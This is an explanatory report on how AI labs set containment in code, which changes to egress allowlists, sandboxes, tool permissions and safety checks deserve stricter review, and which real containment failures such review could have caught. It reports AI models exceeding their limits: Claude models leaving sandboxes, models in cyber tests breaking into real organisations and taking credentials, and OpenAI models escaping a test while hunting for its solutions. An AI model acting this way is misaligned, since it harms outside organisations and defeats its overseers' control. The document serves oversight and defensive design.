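# Review rules for code changes that alter an AI model's own containment

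## How containment is set in code, and the argument for special review

Containment is the set of technical limits, enforced from outside an AI model, on what the model can reach or do. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it turns the text into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the results back as input for its next step. Containment determines which of those actions can succeed, such as whether a command can access files outside one folder or whether a program can contact a website.

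Developers also limit agents by having a person approve their actions and by training the model to behave well, but both methods leave gaps. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the prompts multiplied. Training shapes what a model tends to do, but the model may still be able to act otherwise.

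Engineers set most containment limits in configuration files, which they keep in a repository, the shared store of an organisation's code and its change history. Anyone who can get an edit into the right file can change the limit. At some laboratories AI models now write most of the code, so a model may write a change to its own limits. This raises the question of whether changes to these files need stricter review than changes to other code.

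### Sandboxes, egress rules and tool permissions

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model's code and commands run. Some sandboxes are more isolated than others. Claude Code relies on restrictions in the user's operating system, which let the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and block network use unless someone allows it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and access to little beyond the folder the user has shared. A single line of text sets the sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Under the setting `sandbox_mode = "read-only"`, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read files but cannot edit them without approval.

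An egress rule governs the network traffic that leaves an environment for other systems or the internet. It is usually an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and refuses everything else. Codex starts with network access off. Setting one line to `true` turns it on, and a further setting marks each listed domain name "allow" or "deny". Allowing a plain domain name admits only that host, while allowing an asterisk alone admits every public host that no other entry denies. The list applies only while a separate switch is on. If the network is open and that switch is off, traffic can go anywhere, so someone who sees only the changed line cannot always tell what it permits.

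Tool access is the set of programs, services and credentials a model may use, and a tool permission is one entry in that set. A permission is typically written as a name and a level, such as a database and the word "read". The level can matter more than the name. Anthropic's engineers would deploy an agent far more widely if it could only read a database than if it could write to the live system. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, lists the permissions of an agent that investigates faults. The agent can write new documents, post in company channels and read the logs of running systems, but it cannot deploy the fix it proposes.

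OpenAI already protects one set of these files: when Codex has permission to write in a project folder, the subfolder for its own settings stays read-only. This protects the settings while an agent works on something else. It does not settle what should happen inside a laboratory, where an agent may be assigned to edit the containment code itself and propose the change in the usual way.

### One line, from pull request to running system

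An invented case shows the ordinary route. A laboratory runs its coding agents in sandboxes, and their outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program that compares each request with an allowlist. An engineer wants the agents to test a data-loading program on public sample files, but the site that hosts the files is not on the list. She asks an agent to sort it out. The agent edits the allowlist and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code. The request contains one new line, which the plus sign marks:

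```
  allowed_domains:
    - packages.example.org
    - docs.example.org
+   - files.example.net    # sample data for loader tests
```

Automated tests run first, and all of them pass. They confirm that the file has valid syntax, that the proxy can load it, and that the loader can now fetch its samples. These tests check that things work, but nobody at this laboratory has written one that would fail if a sandbox could reach somewhere it should not. Such a test would check an invariant, a property that must stay true after every change. Clinton says Anthropic does run a round of tests on invariants, and gives the example that one user can never read another user's data.

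The next step is review. At Anthropic, several AI reviewers with narrow assignments read each pull request, conventional security scanners post findings, and human approval is required only for the riskier parts of the code. In the invented laboratory, the engineer's colleague opens the request, sees one changed line, a comment explaining it and a list of passed checks, and approves the request within a minute.

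Merging adds the line to the shared code. A deployment system then copies the updated file to every machine that runs the proxy, and the proxy reloads its list. Every sandbox that uses the list can then contact the new site, including those of agents that have nothing to do with the loader.

The colleague has approved more than the comment suggests, because a site that offers files for download may also accept uploads. Anthropic's engineers reached a similar conclusion after data left a Cowork sandbox through a domain that the allowlist correctly permitted. They used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now think of each entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function an agent can reach at that address.

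The new line also breaks nothing, because it is a loosening change, one that permits more than before. A mistaken tightening change, which permits less, usually shows up the same day, when somebody's job fails. The loader project might take a week, but the line could stay in the file for years.

### How much laboratory code AI writes

An agent wrote the line in this example, which is now normal at the leading laboratories. In August 2026 Clinton put Claude's share of merged code at about 80% and said that an internal Claude agent merges more than half of all code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, defines the percentage as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. That share was above 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

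Estimates of how much code AI writes vary a lot depending on what is counted. Anthropic's leaders have quoted 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier claimed 90% on many teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside analysis, estimated that the share at that time was nearer 50% of merged lines across the company.

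Other laboratories have published less. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in spring 2026 that AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), that could mean 80% of the lines, or only that AI plays some part in 80% of the coding work. The second reading fits better with Brockman's remark that it is hard to know what percentage AI does not write. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's engineers still approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The wider industry seems to be some way behind. EconoTimes also cites a survey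 by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

The volume of AI-written code matters as much as its share. In January Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, reported shipping 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Reading all of those carefully would fill several colleagues' days.

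None of these figures separates containment settings from the rest of the code. Even if AI writes most code changes, it may not write most containment changes, because a laboratory could handle those separately. Clinton mentions entire codebases that require strict human approval but does not name them.

### Four premises

The argument for special review has four premises:

1. A wrong containment change does unusual harm, or is unusually hard to notice.
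2. Ordinary review misses such changes too often.
3. An AI author adds a risk that a human author does not.
4. The extra measures catch enough to repay their cost.

Each of them can fail while the other three hold.

A mistake in containment code could do unusual harm because other safeguards depend on the boundary. Anthropic's engineers point out that a tight perimeter lets them relax oversight and leave an agent to run without step-by-step approval. If the perimeter has a hole, nobody is watching the agent that could get through it. The potential harm has also grown, because Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. But where several layers of containment overlap, one bad line may do no harm, and a good log of outgoing traffic might reveal a strange destination within hours. Mistakes in plenty of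 other code are dangerous too. If containment settings are about as sensitive as login checks or payment code, the existing rules for that code should cover them, and no special rules are needed.

Anthropic has some evidence of what ordinary review misses. In a retrospective analysis, its engineers found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. All of those bugs had reached production. However, the analysis covered bugs of every kind, and because it started from incidents, it left out the bad changes that reviewers stopped, so it cannot be used to calculate how often review misses bad changes. The 93% approval figure has a related weakness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. A one-line allowlist change may even be easier to judge than a thousand-line feature, in which case ordinary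 review would be enough.

An AI author might add risk because an agent that cannot finish its task inside a sandbox has a practical reason to propose a wider one. Anthropic's engineers report that more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and that Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task. A reviewer from the same model family may also overlook what the author overlooked. Clinton disagrees, at least for Anthropic's arrangement, and argues that reviewers with separate, narrow assignments do not share blind spots. Many of Anthropic's staff judge Claude's code to be about as good as human code, but that is an opinion about code overall, not containment settings.

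The argument for special review depends less on the premise about AI authors than it first appears to. If that premise is false and the other three are true, special review still makes sense, and it should apply to every containment change, whoever wrote it. If AI authorship is the only problem, stricter review should apply to all AI-written code, with no special rule for containment.

Whether extra review repays its cost is partly arithmetic. Let *p* be the fraction of containment changes that are harmful and pass ordinary review, *c* the fraction of those that an extra measure catches, *H* the average harm each one does, and *k* the cost of the measure per change. The measure pays for itself when

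*p* × *c* × *H* > *k*

In an invented example, one change in 500 is harmful and would otherwise slip through (*p*), and the extra measure catches a quarter of those (*c*) at a cost of $100 per change. The average harm (*H*) must then exceed $200,000 for the measure to be worth its cost. *H* is larger when harm stays hidden for months, and *p* is larger when the author errs more often than a person would. The catch rate *c* could be close to zero if a second approver simply trusts the first.

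The cost *k* includes delay, and reviewers' time is already scarce. Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and compared those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, review times rose, a larger share of code updates needed revision, and reviews drew more comments. These results show that review now takes more time and effort, but not whether it has become worse, because more comments and revisions could equally come from reviewers catching more problems.

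Three proposals follow from the argument. Two-person approval would require two authorised people to agree to a containment change before it takes effect. Separate repositories would keep containment settings outside the general codebase, with their own owners and access rules. Formal checks would use software to prove that a new configuration keeps a stated invariant, such as "this sandbox cannot reach the internet", in every case covered by the mathematical description of the system. All three depend on telling containment changes apart from other changes, which is harder when a file has no obvious marker such as the word "allowed".

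## Which changes count as containment changes

The allowlist edit in the earlier example was easy to classify because the file only limited traffic. Many changes that affect what a model can reach are in files with other purposes, such as a list of software versions, a shared template or a page of instructions in plain English.

A laboratory could define a containment change by where the changed file is, by which system the change affects, or by how the change alters what the model can reach. These definitions can classify the same ordinary engineering change differently. Regulators of nuclear plants, power grids and card payments face the same choice, and their rules address it more explicitly than any a laboratory has had to write for itself.

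### Location, system and effect

A location rule lists files and folders and sends every change in them to stricter review. Software can apply the rule by comparing file paths with the list, so nobody has to understand a change to classify it. But the rule misses changes to containment settings stored elsewhere, and it sends even spelling corrections in the listed files to stricter review.

A system rule lists components, such as the egress proxy, the program that starts sandboxes and the service that grants tool access. It covers any change to one of them, wherever the files are. To apply it, a laboratory needs an up-to-date inventory of the code, settings and machines that belong to each component.

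An effect rule covers any change that alters what a model can do. It comes closest to what people worry about, but it is the hardest to apply because somebody has to work out a change's effect before knowing how carefully to review the change.

Under the effect rule, a change is loosening if it lets the model reach or do anything it could not before. It is tightening if it removes some of what the model can reach or do and adds nothing. Replacing one permitted domain with another both removes and adds access, and should count as loosening because nobody has reviewed the new permission.

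A containment change is a change to code or settings that alters the technical limits on what a model can reach or do, or the checks that enforce those limits. The definition includes checks because the notation does not capture changes to them. For example, deleting a test that would fail if a sandbox could reach the internet does not alter *R*, but it makes the next mistake more likely to get through. Checks include both tests that run beforehand and logs that people read afterwards, since someone who sees a breach in a log can still stop it.

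A direct change edits the file that states the limit. An indirect change leaves that file alone and edits something it depends on.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies each rule to seven changes that engineers make for ordinary reasons. The effect column uses the full definition, including checks.

| Change | Location rule | System rule | Effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrading the egress proxy | Often missed | Covered | Unknown until someone tests the new version |
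| Adding a connector | Often missed | Covered only if tool access is on the list | Covered |
| Deleting a test of an invariant | Covered only if the list includes tests | Usually missed | Covered, as a change to a check |
| Changing a default value | Often missed | Depends which system owns the default | Covered, wherever no other setting overrides it |
| Turning off logging | Covered only if the list includes log settings | Covered only if logging is on the list | Covered, as a change to a check |
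| Editing instructions for starting other agents | Usually missed | Usually missed | Depends what enforces the limit |
| Tightening a limit | Covered if the file is on the list | Covered if the system is on the list | Covered, but in the safer direction |

An upgrade to the proxy may change only one version number in a general list of software. The new version might interpret the old allowlist differently, for instance by letting one entry cover more addresses than before. The engineer probably expects no change in behaviour, so an effect rule that relied on that expectation would not require review of the upgrade, but a system rule would.

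A connector links a model to an outside service such as a calendar or a customer database. Its code usually sits with the rest of the product, and the team that builds it thinks of it as a feature. Adding a connector also expands the model's tool access, so it counts as a loosening change.

Changes to defaults are easy to miss because they take effect in other projects. Suppose a shared template turns network access off in every sandbox unless a project sets its own value, and 15 of 40 projects rely on that default. Switching the default to on would give those 15 projects' sandboxes network access, even though the pull request includes none of their files.

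Engineers delete tests that fail at random and turn off logs that cost money to store, and both can be sensible. Neither change immediately expands what the model can do, so a reviewer who checks only whether a change gives the model more access will approve both.

Some agents delegate work by starting other agents, following instructions in a text file. One line might tell the agent to give its helpers read-only access. By definition, this line is not containment, because containment works from outside the model and an instruction works only if the model follows it. If a program would block helpers with more than read access even if the agent ignored the line, editing the line is not a containment change. Otherwise, the line is all that keeps the helpers from wider access, and the laboratory should review edits to it strictly until engineers have built a limit outside the model.

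A change that only tightens limits may deserve a faster review, but someone has to confirm that it does nothing else. Whether a pull request adds or removes lines doesn't settle this. Removing a line from an allowlist tightens limits, but removing a "deny" line from a list that otherwise admits everything loosens them. A new block on outgoing traffic tightens a limit, but it can also disable a check by cutting a sandbox off from the server that collects its logs.

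### Rules for nuclear plants, power grids and card payments

Operators of US nuclear reactors constantly modify their plants, but they need the regulator's permission beforehand for only some modifications. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR 50.59) determines which ones. The rule, titled *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the government's online eCFR, defines a change as a modification or addition to, or "removal from, the facility or procedures that affects ..." or "an evaluation that demonstrates that intended functions will be accomplished". Altering the analysis that shows a pump will work therefore counts as a change, just as altering the pump does. Deleting a software test that checks an invariant is much the same kind of change.

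The operator then compares the change with eight criteria:

- Four concern "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment, or the consequences of either.
- Two concern novelty: an accident of a type that nobody has evaluated, or a malfunction with a new result.
- One concerns exceeding or altering a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
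- One concerns departing from the method of evaluation that the safety case relies on.

A change that meets any of the eight criteria needs a licence amendment first. Otherwise the operator may go ahead, unless the plant's licence conditions need amending. The operator must write down the reasons, keep the record, and send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months.

The criteria about novelty would suit containment better than the criteria about increases. A laboratory can tell whether a change opens a kind of access that nobody has analysed before. It rarely knows how often its sandboxes fail, so it could not tell whether a change raised the failure rate by more than a minimal amount.

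Reactor security has a separate rule, section 50.54(p), which requires an operator to get prior approval for any change that "would decrease the effectiveness" of its physical security, guard training or cyber security plans (eCFR). The operator can make other changes to these plans without approval, but must report them within two months and keep records of them for three years. Under the neighbouring paragraph on emergency plans, the operator may skip approval only after performing and keeping an analysis that demonstrates the change does not reduce effectiveness. A laboratory could adopt almost the same wording, requiring permission for changes that loosen containment and a notice for changes that tighten it.

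The security-plan test, whether a change decreased the plan's overall effectiveness, proved hard to apply, though. In a 1995 letter, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described "confusion and inconsistencies" in how operators had used the rule, according to NRC text in the Federal Register. The letter added a screening test for changes that needed no prior approval. Under a test of overall effectiveness, an operator can weaken one measure and make up for it by strengthening another. That could make sense for a plant with guards, fences and alarms, but it makes less sense for a sandbox, where a stronger file restriction does nothing about a hole in the network rules. A laboratory would do better to judge each limit separately.

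Some nuclear rules require review based on what is being changed. eCFR's *Changes to security practices and procedures* requires facilities that hold classified information to get prior approval for any change to their "security procedures and controls, or floor plan", with some exceptions. Nobody has to argue about whether a change makes security less effective, but moving an interior wall could require a written description and a wait for approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* covers much more than security equipment. It requires operators to assess possible harm to security before they make changes to the plant, including maintenance, procedural changes and changes to what operators do. A rule that broad would also require an assessment before changing the instructions for starting other agents.

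The electricity industry offers the clearest case of a rule that moved from a list of covered items to a test of effects. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes cyber security standards for the grid, including CIP-010, which covers configuration changes. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024) marks the new wording against the old. Under the older version, a company records a baseline for each important computer or group of computers: the operating system, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise any change that departs from the baseline. Before the change, it must determine which required security controls "could be impacted by the change", and afterwards it must verify that they still work.

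Turning off logging doesn't change any of those five baseline items. The new version drops the baseline and requires a company to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". Its examples include software updates and changes to network access, authentication, and the configuration of logging and alerts. A change to the password policy counts, but a user changing a password does not. The standard excludes "procedural and physical controls", so it probably wouldn't cover an instruction in a text file.

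The reason for the rewrite also applies to AI sandboxes. NERC wanted to go beyond a baseline-only approach because virtual machines are no longer tied to particular servers, according to *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's order approving the standard. Claude Cowork's sandbox is a virtual machine of this kind. The new version takes effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), so grid companies have time to adjust.

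Companies that handle card payments follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Requirement 1.2.2, as reproduced on the website WithPCI, requires approval and change control for all "changes to network connections and to configurations of NSCs" (network security controls, such as firewalls). A note extends the rule to changes "affecting how [an NSC] performs its security function". Adding, removing or modifying a connection all count, so a new connector would clearly qualify. Some other requirements apply after a "significant change", and the Council's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* includes changes to logging, monitoring and outside service providers in that term.

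Each of the main rules sets a scope that people can check against a document, and effect matters only within that scope. Section 50.59 applies to the plant and procedures that a particular safety report describes, CIP-010 applies to systems that a company has already rated as high or medium impact, and PCI DSS begins with firewalls and connections. The NRC guidance on section 50.59 follows the same order, with an applicability determination, then screening, then a full evaluation. A laboratory could likewise use locations and systems to select changes for a quick screening, then base the amount of review on each change's effect. Screening takes little enough effort to apply broadly, but the later review depends on the screening being correct.

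### A filter rated low risk

In July 2022, more than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, lost mobile, internet and home phone service. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), by the consultancy Xona Partners for the national regulator, traces the outage to a single configuration change that Rogers had rated "Low" risk.

Rogers was upgrading the core of its network, which carries traffic for all its services, in seven phases. It initially rated the risk as "High". The algorithm it used to rate each step factored in earlier success, so after the first phases went well, the rating fell to "Medium", and by the sixth phase it was "Low". Changes rated "Low" did not need extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or laboratory testing.

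At 4:43 on the morning of 8 July, staff cleaning up configuration files deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core. The filter had limited how much routing information those routers passed on. Without it, a flood of routing information reached the core routers, which crashed within minutes. Customers lost access to most services, and many could not reach 9-1-1.

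Recovery was slow, and engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. The delay had little to do with the rating. Engineers could not reach the routers remotely because the network they used for repairs ran over the core that had failed. Many could not phone each other because they were Rogers customers. They had also made several changes the same night and at first suspected the wrong one.

Xona Partners call the low rating an oversight and contrary to industry practice, which treats changes to routing filters as high risk. The algorithm mistakenly rated the project's record instead of the danger of the particular edit. Five successful phases gave some evidence that the team was competent but almost none about deleting this filter, which no earlier phase had involved. A laboratory would repeat the mistake if it lowered the review level for an agent because the agent's last thousand pull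 requests had caused no trouble.

The outage is also evidence against classifying changes by the system they edit. Staff edited the distribution routers, but the core routers failed, so a reviewer who considered only the edited equipment would have missed the harm. Deleting a line from a configuration file also looked like tidying, but it was in effect a loosening change.

A better rating might not have prevented the outage. It would have required a laboratory test, but the test would have caught the problem only if the laboratory equipment carried roughly the real volume of routing information. Xona Partners also say that limiting how much routing data the core routers accepted could have prevented the failure, whatever the change's rating. Rogers has since added that limit, a new risk algorithm and more laboratory testing. In *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers, the regulator CRTC accepts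 that the company has addressed the cause.

### When the approved file stays the same

A change can alter containment indirectly, without editing the file that sets the limit. For example, a deployment file might only tell a program to load its sandbox settings from another folder. Someone who edits the settings in that folder changes the sandbox without touching the deployment file. A reviewer who checks only the deployment file will find it exactly as approved and may be wrong about what it now permits.

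*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) compares the files that an approval covers with the files that a run reads. A run is one execution of a task, such as a deployment. Its authority set, *A*, is every file in the repository that the task's configuration leads it to read, including the file that the reviewer approved. If *S* is the set of files that the approval covers, the approval is sound when *S* contains all of *A*, and exact when *S* = *A*. Hossen calls soundness authority-set integrity. An unsound approval lets some files in *A* change without review, and one that is sound but not exact requires unnecessary reviews.

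Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories, all from ordinary development with no attacker involved. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. A review rule that watched only the approved file would have missed those 296 changes to what the run read.

The share is uncertain. Three repositories account for 203 of the 296 commits, and resampling the repositories gives a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. Hossen also picked repositories in which the approved file leads to others, so the figure does not estimate how common indirect change is in software generally. The count includes any change to a file's contents, so many of the edits may have altered nothing important. Still, the share was 56 of 102 among the repositories whose files set cloud roles, permissions and access rules, which are the closest match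 to containment settings.

These results are evidence against a simple location rule. A laboratory that lists only its allowlists and sandbox files, where people expect to find limits, also needs to list the templates, scripts and shared settings that those files load. Covering all of them would have required a fresh approval for about one commit in ten in Hossen's sample of projects. The rate varied widely by file type. Policy files and their dependencies changed in only 20 of 1,034 commits, while one group of reusable build steps changed in 131 of 277.

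Listing every relevant file is difficult. Hossen drafted 30 such lists, partly with a script, and then checked each link between files by hand. Hossen kept only 8 lists unchanged, corrected 12, and dropped 10, seven of them because they were impossible to complete. Hossen advises taking the list from something a checker can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of the files it read, a declared list that is itself under review, or a rule that covers whole folders. The folder rule is the simplest, but in two of the three cases Hossen tested, one relevant file was outside the obvious folders.

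Some indirect changes leave no trace in the repository, so rules about code changes can't catch them. For example, a website on the allowlist may add an upload page, or the company behind a connector may give it new functions. PCI DSS addresses this by requiring companies to review their network control settings at least every six months, according to WithPCI's *1.2.7 Configurations of NSCs are reviewed at least once every six months*. Companies should then remove any permitted connection that has no current business reason. This review would also catch the forgotten line for the data-loading program.

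### Who should classify a change

The simplest arrangement, in which the author ticks a box marked "containment change", can misclassify changes for two reasons. The author knows what the change is for but may not have considered its other effects, and so can make an honest mistake. The Rogers staff who deleted the filter presumably believed that they were cleaning up. The author also usually wants to merge the change soon, which is a reason to leave the box empty if ticking it leads to slower review.

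If an AI agent writes both a change and its description, the classification is also the agent's output. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to record which files an approval should cover. Their records included every file they should have in 59 of 62 runs. But 16 runs on one deployment, with the same files and prompt, produced five different sets of files. Two of those sets left out all 42 files that described what the deployment would create, though their records looked as complete as the others.

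The agents were also poor at judging when a longer list was necessary. Hossen gave them a way to flag that approving one file was not enough. They used it in 44 of the 48 runs where one file was not enough and in 15 of the 16 where it was, so the flag would be almost useless to a reviewer. The runs date from mid-2026, and the models tested have since had stronger successors, so newer agents may well do better. A laboratory would still need some independent way to find out.

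Critical industries differ in how much they trust whoever wants a change. Under section 50.59, the reactor operator classifies its own changes, subject to the written evaluation and inspections. An older NRC rule for uranium enrichment plants required approval by "a safety review committee" as well as management authorisation. For companies that must meet extra card-payment requirements, WithPCI's *A3.2.2 PCI DSS scope impact for all changes to systems or networks* calls for a formal assessment of every system or network change, with documented sign-off by responsible staff.

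FERC objected to self-classification in the order that approved the new grid standard. NERC had proposed letting companies skip a requirement their equipment could not meet and choose an alternative measure themselves. FERC was concerned that companies would grant themselves exceptions without having to report them. It allowed the exception without requiring advance approval, but told NERC to write criteria for using it, make companies report each use, and send FERC an annual summary. For a laboratory with thousands of changes a week, this approach may be more realistic than review by a committee.

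A workable arrangement would make it easier to classify a change as a containment change than to remove that classification. Software selects changes for screening, using the lists of locations and systems and the record of which files each run reads. The author, the requester or any reviewer can add a change it missed. Only a member of the team responsible for containment who neither wrote nor requested a selected change can decide that it needs no special review, and they record the reason. The remaining changes go through whatever extra measure the laboratory has chosen, such as requiring two people to agree, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls dual authorisation.

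At the rates Hossen measured, a laboratory that merges 1,000 changes a day would screen about 20 of them if its containment settings behave like the policy files, and about 470 if they behave like the reusable build steps. Screening 470 a day would defeat the purpose, because people who screen hundreds of changes a day start approving them without careful review. Keeping containment settings in files that change rarely and load little else would reduce the number to screen.

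The written reasons matter only if somebody reads them. For reactor security plans, NRC inspectors check afterwards that changes made without approval did not weaken the plan. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group critical of nuclear oversight, thinks the equivalent checks under section 50.59 are far too limited. In *NRC May I?*, UCS says inspectors examine less than 1% of evaluations a year, and argues that for each violation they find, there may be 99 others undetected. That holds only if inspectors choose evaluations at random. If they examine the riskiest ones first, the rest probably have a lower rate of violations.

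The group is right that a small sample often misses mistakes. Suppose a laboratory decides 1,000 times in a month that a change needs no special review, and 20 of those decisions are wrong. An auditor who checks 10 at random has about an 82% chance of finding none of the mistakes. With 100 checks, the chance falls to about 12%.

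## Which known containment failures a review rule could have prevented

Screening and audits work only when there is a change to review. In several of the best-documented containment failures, nobody had recently changed anything, or the faulty setting belonged to another company.

AI companies and a British government institute disclosed a series of containment failures in the summer of 2026. The table sorts them by cause. In the last column, review "helps" if a careful reviewer who saw the change before it took effect would have had enough information to spot the problem, though a real reviewer might still have missed it.

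| Failure | Cause | Could review of the change have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' conversations with Claude ran without safety filters for eleven months | Probably a bad change that someone approved | Yes, if the reviewer had checked which traffic the exemption covered |
| Models in an outside firm's tests could reach the internet | The setting was never what people believed | Only if someone had to approve each new test environment on evidence that it was sealed |
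| OpenAI's models escaped a test and entered another company's systems | The boundary had an unknown flaw | Very unlikely |
| Models with internet access acted against real targets | The testers granted access on purpose | It could have added conditions, but would probably not have refused the access |
| An agent's helpers ran without permission checks, and one deleted many jobs | Old instructions skipped the checks at run time | Only if someone had reviewed the instructions again before an agent used them on a sensitive system |

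### A flag that exempted the wrong conversations

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the failure that a review rule would most plausibly have prevented. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Classifiers are a borderline form of containment because they limit what a user can get out of a model more than where the model can go. But they run outside the model, and a setting can turn them off.

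According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers ran on none of the traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap began when the company first deployed models with these safeguards. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have brought suspicious messages to someone's attention.

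Anthropic later had a model screen everything people typed during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The known harm is therefore small, but Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

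The gap opened as soon as the classifiers arrived, so it is unlikely that someone switched them off later. Engineers probably exempted traffic flagged as internal, and the contractors' platforms carried the same flag. That exemption would have looked reasonable in a pull request, since Anthropic's own researchers have to test how models handle dangerous questions. The reviewer would have needed to find out what else carried the flag. The changed lines might not have shown that, just as they might not show everything affected by a changed default in a shared template.

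A list of sensitive systems might not have helped either. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so the platforms could easily have been missing from the list.

The loss of logging should have been easier to catch. Even without knowing where a flag is used, a reviewer can object that it turns off both a limit and the logging for that limit. If the logging had stayed on, staff could have seen messages that the classifiers flagged but did not block. Anthropic's later search suggests there were roughly 40 such transcripts a month from outside its own teams, most of them from deliberate tests.

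The approved domain through which data left a Cowork sandbox is another case in which a reviewer could have seen the line that mattered.

### Tests that nobody had sealed

Irregular, a security firm that builds tests for AI developers, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online, and Claude models entered real organisations' systems.

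Anthropic discovered its three incidents only after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own on 21 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, halted all cyber evaluations the same day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found that six had led to break-ins at three organisations.

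In the incident Anthropic considered most serious at the time, Claude took login credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long commentary on Anthropic's disclosures, treats 141,006 as the number of times that a model had unintended open access. Anthropic describes the figure more loosely, as the number of runs in which Claude could have obtained access. Six in 141,006 is therefore not the share of sandboxes that were open, and nobody can calculate how often a model with an open connection misused it without knowing how many of those sandboxes were open.

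The first search also missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Irregular's tests had therefore been open to the internet, at least some of the time, for about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases of similar severity.

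Irregular has said little in public. A spokesperson called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether the problem had affected other clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Meta had just disclosed that a mistake by its evaluation partner let its model get online and hack an organisation, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026). The OpenAI case is presumably not the escape of 21 July, which had a different cause. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had disclosed two more escapes by mid-August.

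In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the tests had run without their isolation controls configured and that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. The mistake had gone unnoticed for months.

Reviewers have trouble catching a missing control because, if nobody wrote the line that seals the sandbox, they see nothing to object to. A rule at Anthropic would not have covered these tests anyway, because the environment belonged to Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists automated review of infrastructure changes among the company's existing protections, but the company admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

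Review could have helped if Irregular or its clients had treated every new test environment as a change that needed approval, and had approved it only after a test showed that the environment was sealed. Even then, the test would have done more than the review to prevent the failure.

Anthropic describes the cause as both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. If each company believed the other had closed the connection, one person at each could have signed off on the tests without checking, and the two signatures would have made people more confident without any evidence that the connection was closed.

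The open connection was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also disregarded or misread evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents.

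### An unknown flaw, and access granted on purpose

OpenAI's July incident began in a test environment that was isolated, as far as anyone knew. Its models escaped through a then-unknown vulnerability and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to Fortune (2026). The models were looking for the solutions to the test they were taking, according to Willison (2026).

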